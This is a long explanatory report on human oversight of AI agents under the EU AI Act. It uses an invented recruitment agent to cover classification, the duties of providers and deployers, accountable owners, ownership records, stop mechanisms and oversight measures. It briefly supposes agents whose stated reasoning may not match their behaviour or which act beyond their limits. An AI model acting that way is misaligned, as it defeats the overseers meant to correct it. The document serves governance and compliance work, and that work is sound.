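# Human oversight roles and accountability for AI agents under conformity assessment

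## AI agents, high-risk systems and conformity assessment

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few practices, imposes few or no requirements on most AI systems, and imposes the strictest requirements on high-risk systems. Before a company can sell a high-risk system in the EU, it must show that the system meets these requirements, in a process called conformity assessment. One requirement is human oversight, which means that people must be able to follow what the system does and correct or stop it.

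That requirement is harder to meet for an AI agent than for software that only produces a score, because the agent may already have sent an email or changed a record before anyone checks. Who must oversee the agent, and what powers and training they need, depends first on how the law classes the agent and which organisation counts as its maker.

### What counts as an AI agent

The AI Act does not define "AI agent". The European Commission's guidance page for companies, *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, gives a working description in which an agent takes in information from its environment and acts on that information. One example of an action is a function call, the instruction an AI model uses to operate another piece of software.

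The Commission's view is that agents need no category of their own because two existing definitions, "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model", cover them. The amended Act, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. An email to a job applicant easily counts as such an output. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that developers can build into many different products. An agent will typically contain such a model and, because it also has some kind of interface, will itself be an AI system.

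Two sets of rules can apply to one agent, and they often apply to two companies, the laboratory that trained the model and the firm that built the agent on top of it. The conformity assessment concerns the finished system, so it applies to the firm that built the agent.

The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that members of the Act's Advisory Forum met on 16 November and discussed agents as one possible topic for their future advice.

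### A recruitment agent as worked example

The following example and its figures are invented. A software company develops a recruitment agent and sells it to a large employer. The agent reads 400 job applications a day and proposes to reject 300 of them. Of those 300 proposals, 15 are wrong because the applicant met the employer's criteria for the job. The agent also books interviews by writing to applicants and adding entries to the recruiters' calendars.

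If 15 of the agent's 300 proposed rejections each day are wrong, its error rate is 5%. A recruiter who approves the whole list unread turns away 15 suitable people a day, or 75 in a five-day week. A recruiter who reads the list has to find the 5% of proposals that are wrong, with nothing on the screen to mark them. Bookings raise a different problem because, while a rejection takes effect only when a person confirms it, an invitation takes effect when the agent sends it, unless the software company has built in a step where someone can intervene.

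### How an agent becomes high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover the two routes into the high-risk class. An agent's purpose may be among the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, or the agent may belong to a product under one of the laws in Annex I.

Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Working in one of these areas does not by itself make a system high-risk, because the annex gives an exhaustive list of particular uses within each area. Under employment, it lists recruitment and selection. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law for the general public, gives CV-sorting software as an example. The recruitment agent sorts CVs and performs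 other tasks as well.

Whether the Act classifies a system as high-risk depends on its intended purpose, the use for which the provider means it. The Act defines that purpose by the provider's instructions for use and technical documentation, as well as its sales materials and statements. If a company calls its agent a general office assistant in the manual but pitches it to personnel departments as a way to screen applicants, the pitch also counts. The provider must settle the classification before the system goes on the market.

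In the chapter on Annex III, the European Commission explains that a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class by requiring a person to approve its outputs, because approval does not change what the system is for. A recruitment agent remains high-risk even if a recruiter confirms each of its 300 rejections by hand. Human oversight is one of the requirements the law imposes once a system is classified as high-risk.

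Article 6(3) exempts systems that fall under a listed use but pose no significant risk. The provider must show that at least one of four conditions holds, for instance that the system performs only a narrow procedural task or only does preparatory work for a human assessment. The degree of human involvement can help the provider's case here, as evidence of how small the system's task is. But a system that profiles people never qualifies. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, explicitly including performance at work. An agent that judges applicants against the criteria for a job almost certainly does this, so the software company could not rely on the exemption.

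Agents raise a further difficulty because developers often assemble them from several parts. One module might read the CVs, a second rank them and a third write to the applicants, and the provider might argue that each is harmless on its own. The Commission would assess such parts together wherever their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual, explicitly including agentic systems that coordinate through linked actions. A procedural part can still qualify for the exemption if it is genuinely separable and does not contribute to the decision. A stand-alone tool that reserves meeting rooms might qualify. In the worked example, the same system judges applicants and invites them, so the booking function is part of the high-risk system.

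Under the Annex I route, an agent is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the listed EU laws, such as those on medical devices, or a safety component of such a product, and if that law requires an outside body to assess the product. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, narrowed what counts as a safety component. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, which excludes functions that serve only convenience, efficiency or user assistance. A component whose failure would endanger people or property still counts. An agent that halts an infusion pump when the dose looks wrong would be a safety component, but one that orders spare parts for the pump most likely would not. The regulation also removed machinery largely from the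 AI Act's direct reach, and the Commission is to write matching requirements into the separate law on machinery instead.

Much of this reading rests on draft guidelines, which the Commission published for consultation on 19 May 2026. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide, the consultation was extended to 23 July, and the Commission has said that it will adopt the final text by the end of 2026. No final version appears to have come out by early December. Even the final guidelines will not be binding. *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high-risk AI systems*, by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, points out that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority, although national authorities are likely to follow the Commission's line. The uncertainty is small for the recruitment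 agent, because Annex III itself lists recruitment. The treatment of linked agents is less certain, since the Commission could still reword it.

### Provider, deployer and conformity assessment

The Act divides responsibility mainly between the provider and the deployer. The provider is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority in a professional setting. In the example, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

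An employer that builds a recruitment agent in-house and runs it under its own name is both provider and deployer, because putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. The Act covers providers anywhere in the world that sell into the Union. It also covers providers and deployers outside the Union if people use the system's output inside it.

Article 3(20) defines conformity assessment as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system meets the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. These cover risk management, data quality, technical documentation, logging, information for deployers, human oversight (Article 14), and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

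Under this definition, the assessment covers the system, which the provider must have in order before the first sale. But the people who will oversee the recruitment agent work for the employer, and at the time of the assessment the provider may not know who they are or how many applications each will handle. The provider can therefore show only that the system allows effective oversight and that the instructions for use set out what the employer should do. The employer, as deployer, is responsible for following those instructions.

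A conformity assessment body is an outside organisation that carries out such assessments. It becomes a notified body once a national authority designates it under the Act. Outside assessment is the exception for the uses in Annex III. According to the recitals to the European Union's amending regulation, notified bodies are currently involved in that area only for biometric systems. The software company would therefore carry out its own assessment of the recruitment agent, using the procedure known as internal control.

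### When the rules apply

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules for the uses in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending regulation postponed the high-risk rules by sixteen months for Annex III and by a year for Annex I. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026 and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Annex III rules were due to apply. The main dates below follow the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026.

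| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency towards people who deal with an AI system |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses in Annex III, recruitment among them |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products under Annex I |

The postponement covers the classification rules, the requirements for systems, and the duties of providers and deployers. So as of December 2026, recruitment agents do not need a conformity assessment, though an agent that writes to applicants already falls under the transparency rules.

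Recital 39 of the European Union's amending regulation explains the scope of the grace period for systems that reach the market before the high-risk rules apply. Once a provider has lawfully placed a single unit on the market, it may supply more units of the same type and model without new obligations, as long as the design stays the same. A significant design change ends the exemption and brings in the full requirements, including conformity assessment. This exemption suits a machine that leaves the factory in its final form better than it suits an agent, because a software company may replace an agent's underlying model or connect a new tool several times a year. The recital contains no test for telling a significant change from a minor one.

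### Which standards exist

The legislators gave the late arrival of standards as one of their main reasons for the delay. Article 14 and the articles around it state in general terms what a system must achieve. Harmonised standards, which the European standards organisations write at the Commission's request, turn these general requirements into technical specifications that a provider can follow.

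If a provider complies with a harmonised standard that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, its system benefits from a presumption of conformity with the corresponding legal requirements. According to the Commission's questions and answers on standardisation, public authorities then bear the burden of disproving conformity. The Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* limits the presumption to the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 that the cited standard, or the cited part of it, covers.

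The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including human oversight. It sent the first request in May 2023 to CEN and CENELEC, the two European committees responsible, with a deadline of April 2025. They missed both that deadline and an extended one of August 2025.

One harmonised standard, EN 18286:2026, now applies. It covers the quality management system, meaning the documented policies, roles and procedures by which a provider keeps its AI systems compliant. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July and already described it as harmonised. The standard became applicable only on 14 October 2026, when the Commission's decision citing it appeared in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The Commission does not regard ISO/IEC 42001,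 an older international standard for AI management systems, as a substitute, because its goals and definitions differ from those of the Act.

As of October 2026, European Parliament Research listed all the other standards, including the one on human oversight, as still in development. CEN-CENELEC's draft risk management standard, *AI Risk Management* (2026), for example, went to the national standards bodies for comment in May 2026. A provider preparing the recruitment agent today can therefore gain a presumption of conformity for its quality management but not for its oversight measures, and has to argue from the wording of Article 14 that those measures are good enough. The new application dates are fixed, so this will still be the case on 2 December 2027 if the oversight standard is late again.

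## Who answers for an agent's operation

When a recruitment agent rejects a suitable applicant, three parties are involved: the software company that built the agent, the employer that runs it, and the recruiter who confirmed the rejection. The AI Act places its duties on the software company, as provider, and the employer, as deployer. Each company decides which of its people answer for the agent, but the Act regulates that decision more closely for the provider.

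### Oversight duties of the provider and the deployer

Under Article 14(3), the provider can build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Before putting the system on the market, the provider must choose measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The software company might build a screen on which a recruiter confirms each rejection, and specify in the instructions for use that the recruiter must open the applicant's CV first.

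Article 26 requires the employer to assign oversight to suitable people and to use and monitor the agent according to the instructions. The employer must also keep any logs under its control for at least six months.

The employer, as deployer, must also tell applicants when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them, according to the European Commission's page *Article 26*. Under Article 86, an applicant can ask the employer to explain the agent's role in a rejection and the main elements of the decision, if the rejection significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

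Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the deployer's duties are too limited. On their reading, the deployer must appoint competent overseers, monitor the agent and suspend it if a risk arises, but need not implement the oversight measures the provider specifies. They doubt that the general duty to follow the provider's instructions extends to setting up complex oversight mechanisms. They find this hard to justify, because the deployer is closest to what the agent does in practice.

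The wording of the Act, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, supports a stricter reading. Article 13(3)(d) requires the provider to include the Article 14 oversight measures in the instructions for use, and Article 26(1) requires the deployer to follow those instructions. Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". That phrase would make little sense if the deployer could ignore the measures. An employer therefore most likely breaches Article 26 if it lets recruiters confirm rejections without opening the CV when the instructions tell them to open it.

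The criticism is stronger when the instructions are vague. If they only tell recruiters to "review rejections with appropriate care", the employer has very little to breach. The software company also has a commercial reason to stay vague, since employers buy the agent to save recruiters' time. But vague instructions are a legal risk for the software company, which must show that people can oversee the agent effectively. Without a harmonised standard on oversight, it is unclear how specific the instructions must be.

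### When the employer becomes the provider

Under Article 25, an employer takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The employer then needs its own quality management system, technical documentation and conformity assessment.

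A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the intended purpose. Suppose the employer connects the recruitment agent to its email system so that rejections go out without a recruiter's confirmation. The software company assessed the agent with that confirmation step in place. Removing it affects compliance with Article 14, so the employer would very likely become the provider of the altered agent. Switching calendar programs would probably not have this effect. The provider can reduce the uncertainty by listing in the instructions the changes it has already assessed.

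An employer can start screening job applicants with a general-purpose office agent without changing any code. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the Commission's draft guidelines would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service.

If the original provider has genuinely excluded high-risk uses and an employer screens applicants with the agent anyway, the employer becomes the provider. The original provider must normally help. Since the July 2026 amendment, this help explicitly includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But the original provider owes none of it if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The employer would then have to demonstrate the system's conformity without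 the documents it needs, so in most cases it should not use that agent for recruitment.

### Fines and compensation

Providers and deployers that breach their duties face the same maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises and small mid-caps (the next size up), the maximum is the lower of the two.

This rule can produce very different maximum fines for two companies that share one agent. An employer with a turnover of €2 billion faces a fine of up to €60 million, while a software company that is a small enterprise with a turnover of €20 million faces at most €600,000. In this case, the employer carries most of the financial risk.

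Authorities cannot impose these fines over recruitment until the duties apply in December 2027. When setting the amount, they must consider whether the organisation acted intentionally or negligently, and what technical and organisational measures it took. An employer that can show who approved the agent's limits, and why, can therefore use that evidence in its defence.

The fines in Article 99 apply to "operators", a term that covers providers and deployers but not their staff. A self-employed recruiter who uses an agent professionally can be a deployer, but an employee who uses it under an employer's authority is not. An employed recruiter who confirms a wrong rejection therefore does not face these fines, although the employer may discipline them.

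None of this money goes to the applicant. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, lets people claim compensation from the maker of a defective product, including software, without proving fault. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. But it covers only death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, so a lost job opportunity or discrimination is not enough on its own. A rejected applicant would usually have to bring a claim under national employment or anti-discrimination law, most likely against the employer.

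### Who answers inside each company

Under Article 17(1)(m), the provider's quality management system must include an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff. The framework must cover everything else the article lists, including design, testing, data management, risk management, incident reporting and contact with authorities. A small company may scale the system to its size but must still reach the level of protection the Act requires. The provider must keep the documentation for ten years after the agent goes on the market.

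Under clause 5.3 of EN 18286, the harmonised standard on quality management, top management may delegate responsibility but keeps accountability. For example, the software company's managers can assign an engineer to test the stop button, but they still have to answer for it if the engineer never runs the test. Named roles must also approve risk controls, so an assessor should be able to find out who decided that a confirmation screen was enough to control the risk of wrong rejections.

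No similar provision applies to the deployer. The employer must appoint overseers with authority and support, but the Act does not require it to record which manager is responsible for providing these. An employer can therefore formally comply with Article 26 while nobody above the recruiters feels responsible for the agent. This gap is a stronger reason to call the deployer's duties thin than the one Gardhouse and colleagues give.

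The Act does not require either company to appoint a named compliance officer. A person must sign the EU declaration of conformity and give their name and function. A provider outside the Union must appoint an authorised representative inside it, which can be a company. For remote biometric identification, the system's logs must record who verified a match. None of these requirements makes anyone answerable for how an agent runs from day to day.

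Article 15 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation goes further by requiring a manufacturer to have at least one "person responsible for regulatory compliance" with proven expertise. This person ensures that the manufacturer checks its devices before release, keeps the documentation up to date and meets its reporting duties. The manufacturer may not penalise the person for doing this work properly.

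The United Kingdom's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which covers most financial firms, puts more pressure on individuals. Regulators approve senior managers before they start, and each manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can take action against the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The risk of a personal penalty gives managers a strong reason to ask questions before an agent goes live. It may also lead them to collect paperwork mainly to protect themselves.

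### What an accountable owner does

An employer that wants one person to answer for its agent has to create the role itself. The most detailed public guidance is Singapore's framework for agentic AI, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote for organisations. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a press release from the country's digital ministry, announced the framework on 22 January. IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

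IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) holds that the organisations deploying agents and the humans overseeing them remain accountable for what the agents do. IMDA suggests that senior leaders define the permitted uses, the limits on data access and the escalation process. Product teams build and monitor the agent, security teams protect it, and users follow the usage policies and report problems.

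One of IMDA's case studies describes a role close to that of an accountable owner. PwC Singapore uses agents to draft sections of internal reports, and a "use case owner" confirms that this use meets a real business need. The owner remains accountable for responsible use and for making sure that human oversight is in place. Other teams advise on risk, maintain the software and review the drafts. Because the companies supplied the case studies themselves, the studies show how firms organise the work but are weak evidence that the arrangements prevent errors.

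The most sensible owner for the recruitment agent would be a senior manager in recruitment rather than IT, because the main harm is a bad hiring decision. The owner approves the agent's purpose, permissions and limits. IMDA advises people not to give an agent access they do not have themselves, so a head of recruitment who cannot open salary files should not let the agent open them either.

Software can enforce such limits. At Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, the human resources director issues a digital credential to a payroll agent before each monthly run. The credential defines which employee records the agent can access and the maximum total payment. The system blocks any action outside those limits, even if the agent's reasoning led to it. An employer could cap the recruitment agent's daily invitations in a similar way, which is much more reliable than asking the agent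 in its prompt to limit them.

The owner also has to fund the oversight. If the agent proposes 300 rejections a day and a recruiter needs three minutes to check each one, the checks take 15 hours a day, which requires two full-time recruiters. An owner who can get only one should reduce the number of applications the agent handles or delay its introduction. Approving the full workload anyway would mean accepting that nobody properly checks half of the rejections.

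Some risk will remain. If recruiters catch 12 of the 15 wrong proposals each day, three suitable applicants a day still lose their chance, or 15 in a five-day week. IMDA recommends that organisations decide whether such residual risk is tolerable, and it makes sense for the owner to make and sign that decision. The owner's signature does not take away any of the applicants' rights or make unlawful discrimination acceptable.

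After launch, the owner approves changes to the agent. A new model or tool can alter the agent's behaviour well beyond the task it was meant to improve, so IMDA recommends defining in advance which changes trigger a review. The pharmaceutical company MSD sorts its agents into five levels of agency and requires more scrutiny at the higher levels. For the recruitment agent, the owner also needs legal advice on whether a change would make the employer a provider.

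Finally, the owner must be able to suspend the agent, even when managers are waiting for candidates, and to retire it. Retiring the agent includes revoking its access rights, because otherwise it could still write to applicants with nobody supervising it.

### Registers of agent identities

An organisation with several hundred agents cannot rely on memory to know who owns each one. Identity systems already control what employees can access. They now do the same for agents and can record the person responsible for each one.

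Microsoft's guide *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints* uses "owner" to mean a technical administrator who manages an agent's configuration. The accountable owner in this report corresponds to Microsoft's "sponsor", who is accountable for the agent's purpose, lifecycle decisions and access reviews. An employer that copies the "owner" field into its compliance records could therefore name an IT administrator who has no say over recruitment. The field may not even contain a person, since Microsoft also allows a software identity to own a blueprint, which is a template for creating agents.

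Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about when an agent must have a sponsor. Creating an agent identity requires a human sponsor according to one page, but organisations can assign sponsors afterwards according to another. A blueprint's sponsor can also be a group. An employer should therefore check its register for agents with no sponsor and for groups in which no individual has accepted the role.

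IMDA recommends giving each agent a unique identity in a central register and tying it to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. If the aim is human accountability, the record must also link any supervising agent to a person, because an agent cannot answer to an authority. A department likewise needs a named head. IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems do not work well when one agent acts for several people with different permissions, or creates further agents to do part of its work.

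A register makes it easier to find the person responsible for an agent and to withdraw the agent's permissions, but it contains no evidence that this person has ever examined the agent's decisions.

### How responsibility can fall between companies

The recruitment agent depends on companies besides its builder and its user. Suppose a separate supplier provides the tool that extracts text from CVs, and an update makes the tool drop the last page of long documents. The agent now misses part of many experienced applicants' work history and proposes to reject them. The recruiters see only the agent's summaries, which look complete, and confirm the rejections.

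| Company | Position under the Act | How responsibility can slip |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Provider of a general-purpose AI model, with duties to inform companies that build on it | The model worked correctly on the text it received |
| Tool supplier | Often neither a provider nor a deployer; mainly bound by contract | The contract may not require notice of updates |
| Agent builder | Provider of the high-risk system | It may not know that the tool has changed |
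| Employer | Deployer | The instructions may not tell recruiters to compare summaries with CVs |

Under the Act, the agent builder must ensure that the whole system meets the requirements, including resilience to errors that arise from its interaction with other systems. The builder cannot avoid this duty by blaming a supplier. If the instructions told recruiters to open the CVs and the employer let them skip this step, the employer is also at fault.

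In practice, responsibility, control and knowledge lie with different parties, and none of them sees the whole risk. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many-hands problem". They consider tool suppliers the hardest case, because these companies can shape what an agent does without being providers of an AI system or model.

Article 25(4) partly addresses this. It requires the agent builder and its suppliers to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help the builder needs to comply. The July 2026 amendment added fines for breaches of this paragraph, but they apply to "providers and operators", and a company that supplies only an ordinary text-extraction tool does not appear to fit the Act's definition of either. Authorities might therefore be able to fine the agent builder for a missing agreement but not the tool supplier. The requirement for an agreement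 also does not cover tools released publicly under a free and open-source licence, so a builder that uses one has to do its own testing.

Responsibility is less clear if the employer, not the software company, connects the tool. The software company can argue that it never assessed the agent with that tool, while the employer can argue that the agent was sold as able to work with outside tools. Responsibility would depend on whether the instructions covered such connections and whether the change counted as a substantial modification.

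IMDA advises deployers to settle these points by contract, to ask for logs of an agent's tool calls, and to reconsider the deployment if gaps remain. MSD is stricter and by default restricts agents built into purchased software to the vendor's products. A similar rule would make the recruitment agent less useful but make faults easier to trace.

### The moral crumple zone

When several companies share the blame, the recruiter who pressed "confirm" can become the easiest person to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that a human operator can likewise absorb the blame for an automated system's failure, protecting the system and the companies behind it, even though the operator had little control over it.

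One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Investigators and the press largely blamed the operators, who had believed an open valve was closed because of a misleading control-room light. Another is the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly manually in conditions they had little practice with because of automation. In both cases people made mistakes, but designers and managers had made those mistakes likely.

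The objection applies to the recruitment agent. If the employer gives one recruiter an hour to confirm 300 rejections, the recruiter has 12 seconds for each. The record will show a human decision for every rejection, although the recruiter had no realistic chance of finding the 15 errors.

One reply is that personal accountability makes people more careful. Jauhiainen (2025), in *Effective human oversight in Artificial Intelligence*, concludes from a literature review that accountability improves people's task performance and how they gather and process information. Holding overseers accountable could therefore make their oversight more effective. The source is a bachelor's thesis without experiments of its own, so it only weakly supports a claim about AI overseers. Accountability could plausibly help a recruiter who has time to read the CVs, but it will not make 12 seconds enough. Jauhiainen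 also discusses the unfair allocation of accountability and warns that oversight can become a symbolic measure that helps others avoid accountability.

A stronger reply is that the AI Act fines organisations and requires the employer to give overseers authority and support. This protects the recruiter from the Act's fines, but not from an internal investigation that goes no further than the person who pressed the button. IMDA is more ambiguous because it names both organisations and human overseers as accountable. But it also expects organisations to audit whether oversight works, which makes an impossible workload the organisation's problem.

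Naming an accountable owner helps only if that person has real power over the agent. A head of recruitment who cannot hire another recruiter or switch the agent off would, like the overseer below them, be blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. The ownership record should therefore list the owner's powers as well as their name.

### An ownership record for the recruitment agent

The Act does not prescribe an ownership record for deployers. The following one-page example, with invented names and figures, shows a record the employer could keep.

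| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Recruitment agent, version 3.2; identity RA-01 in the company register |
| Accountable owner | Anna Berg, head of recruitment; deputy: Tomas Reil |
| Technical administrator | Leila Haddad, IT; manages access but does not approve uses |
| Provider's contact | Product compliance lead at the software company |
| Approved purpose | Sort outside applications and book first interviews |
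| Excluded uses | Promotions, performance reviews and dismissals |
| Permissions | Read applications, propose rejections, send invitations, add entries to recruiters' calendars |
| Limits | No rejection without a recruiter's confirmation; at most 100 invitations a day |
| Oversight budget | 15 recruiter hours a day for up to 300 proposed rejections |
| Remaining risk | Up to 3 wrong rejections a day after review; Berg accepts this until 30 June 2028 |
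| Changes | Berg approves new models, tools and permissions after legal and technical review |
| Suspension | Berg or Reil can suspend the agent at any time without further approval |
| Retirement | IT revokes all access on the same day; the employer keeps the logs for the required period |
| Signatures | Berg, and the board member who provides the budget |

The board member signs because Berg cannot guarantee the 15 hours alone. If the company later cuts the recruitment team, the recorded conditions for running the agent no longer hold, and Berg has written authority to suspend it. Because the accepted risk has an end date, the two signatories must review the error figures again before the agent can continue. The software company needs a corresponding record under its own accountability framework, because Berg can restrict or stop the agent but cannot repair it.

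## Defining an oversight role

Anna Berg's ownership record reserves 15 recruiter hours a day for checking the agent's proposals, but it doesn't specify what the recruiters should look at, how quickly they must react, or what they may do when they find a mistake. These points make up the overseer's role. The software company has to settle most of them while designing the agent, because a recruiter cannot hold back an email if the agent has no function for doing so.

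### The five abilities in Article 14(4)

Article 14(4) lists five abilities that a high-risk system must give its overseers "as appropriate and proportionate" (European Commission, *Article 14*, as amended to July 2026). The wording is the same whether the software gives advice or takes actions, but in practice each ability is harder to provide when it takes actions.

Overseers must first be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and to monitor it for anomalies. For the rejections, a recruiter mainly needs to know where the agent judges badly, for example with career breaks or foreign qualifications. For the bookings, the recruiter also needs to know which tools the agent can use and to see its steps in order. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out that a series of individually harmless steps can add up to a violation. For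 example, the agent may read one applicant's file and then write to another applicant, and the message may contain data from the file.

Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. The Act mentions this particularly for systems that inform or recommend human decisions, which fits the rejection list. The bookings carry a different risk because the agent asks the recruiter nothing, so a screen without warnings may mean either that all 100 invitations were correct or that nobody has looked at them. Since the Act requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of the bias, a provider might try to comply with a sentence in the manual, which would be weak protection.

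The third ability is to interpret the output correctly. AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, recommends in its guide to Article 14 that explanations include counterfactuals, which describe what would have had to be different for another result. For example, a recruiter might learn that the agent would have shortlisted an applicant if they had had one more year of experience. When the agent makes a booking, the recruiter has to work out why. The agent's written reasoning is an unreliable guide because, as the law firm Bristows warns, it may not reflect what drove the behaviour.

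Fourth, overseers must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A recruiter who disregards a proposed rejection does not act on it, and one who overrides it makes a different decision, such as inviting the applicant. Reversing means undoing something that has already happened, which is rarely necessary when the system only gives advice. If the system has already sent an invitation, however, the recruiter can delete the calendar entry, but the applicant may have read the email.

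Finally, overseers must be able to intervene or to halt the system in a safe state, through a stop button or a similar procedure. If the agent only sorted applications, recruiters could switch it off and read the rest themselves. But if it stops after sending an invitation and before adding the calendar entry, the applicant has an appointment no recruiter knows about. The software company therefore has to define a safe state. For the recruitment agent, this could mean that it sends nothing more, loses its access to email and calendars, and leaves the recruiters a list of unfinished bookings.

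### Two people for remote biometric identification

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, the recognition of people at a distance by features such as their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police and border authorities are among the most likely users of such systems, so the exception could make the rule much less effective in practice.

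The word "separately" matters because a second reviewer who can see the first one's verdict may repeat it. Suppose a recruiter who checks the agent's proposals overlooks 20% of the errors, or 3 of the 15 wrong rejections a day. If a second recruiter had to confirm each rejection and independently overlooked 20% as well, only 4% would get through, or 0.6 wrong rejections a day instead of 3. But if both recruiters rely on the same misleading summary, they will tend to overlook the same cases, and the second check will catch far fewer errors. A second check also doubles the review time. Since recruitment does not fall under Article 14(5), the employer could reasonably limit it to doubtful cases.

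### The draft European standard on oversight

The European standards committees are turning Article 14 into technical requirements in a draft called prEN 18229-3. The German edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), appeared on 7 August 2026, and the public could comment on it until 7 October. When VDE, the German electrical engineering association, published *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) in February, it still expected the oversight rules to be in EN 18229-1, together with those on logging and transparency.

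No result of the enquiry appears to have come out by early December. A formal vote normally follows an enquiry, but CEN and CENELEC (2025) said in October 2025 that they could skip the vote if the enquiry was positive and deal with the comments in the next version. An exceptional and temporary decision to speed up AI standards allows this. They took that decision before oversight had its own document, so it may not cover this draft. If it does, the standard could arrive sooner, but a fault that commenters found in October could remain in the first edition.

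The full draft costs at least €105.20, but its contents list is free. Access to the drafting process is a wider concern. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called on the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The draft standard is primarily for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, according to *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, a page by the British standards body BSI, so it is written mainly for the software company. The contents list that DIN published starts with risk scenarios and the time available to react, then covers the choice of measure, the workload and the overseer's powers. Even without the full text, this is a sensible order for designing a role,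 as long as the software company takes the actual requirements from Article 14.

### From risk scenario to oversight measure

A risk scenario has to be specific enough for someone to recognise it when it happens. A recruiter given the scenario "the agent proposes to reject an applicant who meets the criteria" knows what to look for and where, while "the agent makes a mistake" is too vague.

The time available to react starts when someone could notice the problem and ends when it is too late to prevent the harm. The provider can often lengthen this time. A recruiter has no time to stop an invitation that the software sends immediately, but has as long as necessary if the software holds unusual invitations until someone releases them.

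The draft's contents list includes three categories of oversight measure. In a retrospective review, a person examines what the system has already done. In an alert-triggered intervention, software alerts a person when it detects a preset condition. In continuous monitoring, a person follows the system while it runs. The choice depends partly on how quickly a person must react. A monthly review is too late to stop an email, while a pattern that takes weeks to develop does not require continuous monitoring.

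| Risk scenario | Time to react | Measure | What the overseer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent proposes to reject a suitable applicant | Until a recruiter confirms the rejection | A recruiter checks every proposal | Disregard or override it |
| The agent drafts an invitation with the wrong details | Until a recruiter releases the held message | Software holds unusual invitations and sends an alert | Correct or cancel the message |
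| A fault makes the agent send invitations over and over | Seconds | Software stops the agent at a fixed limit and sends an alert | Keep the agent stopped and clean up |
| The agent rejects older applicants more often over several weeks | Weeks | Recruiters review past decisions every month | Reopen rejections and have the agent suspended |

The draft has a heading on cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. The repeated invitations are one such case because no recruiter can react within seconds. Software has to stop the agent before a person decides what happens next. The recruitment agent does not need continuous monitoring, which suits systems whose surroundings change from minute to minute in ways software cannot reliably detect.

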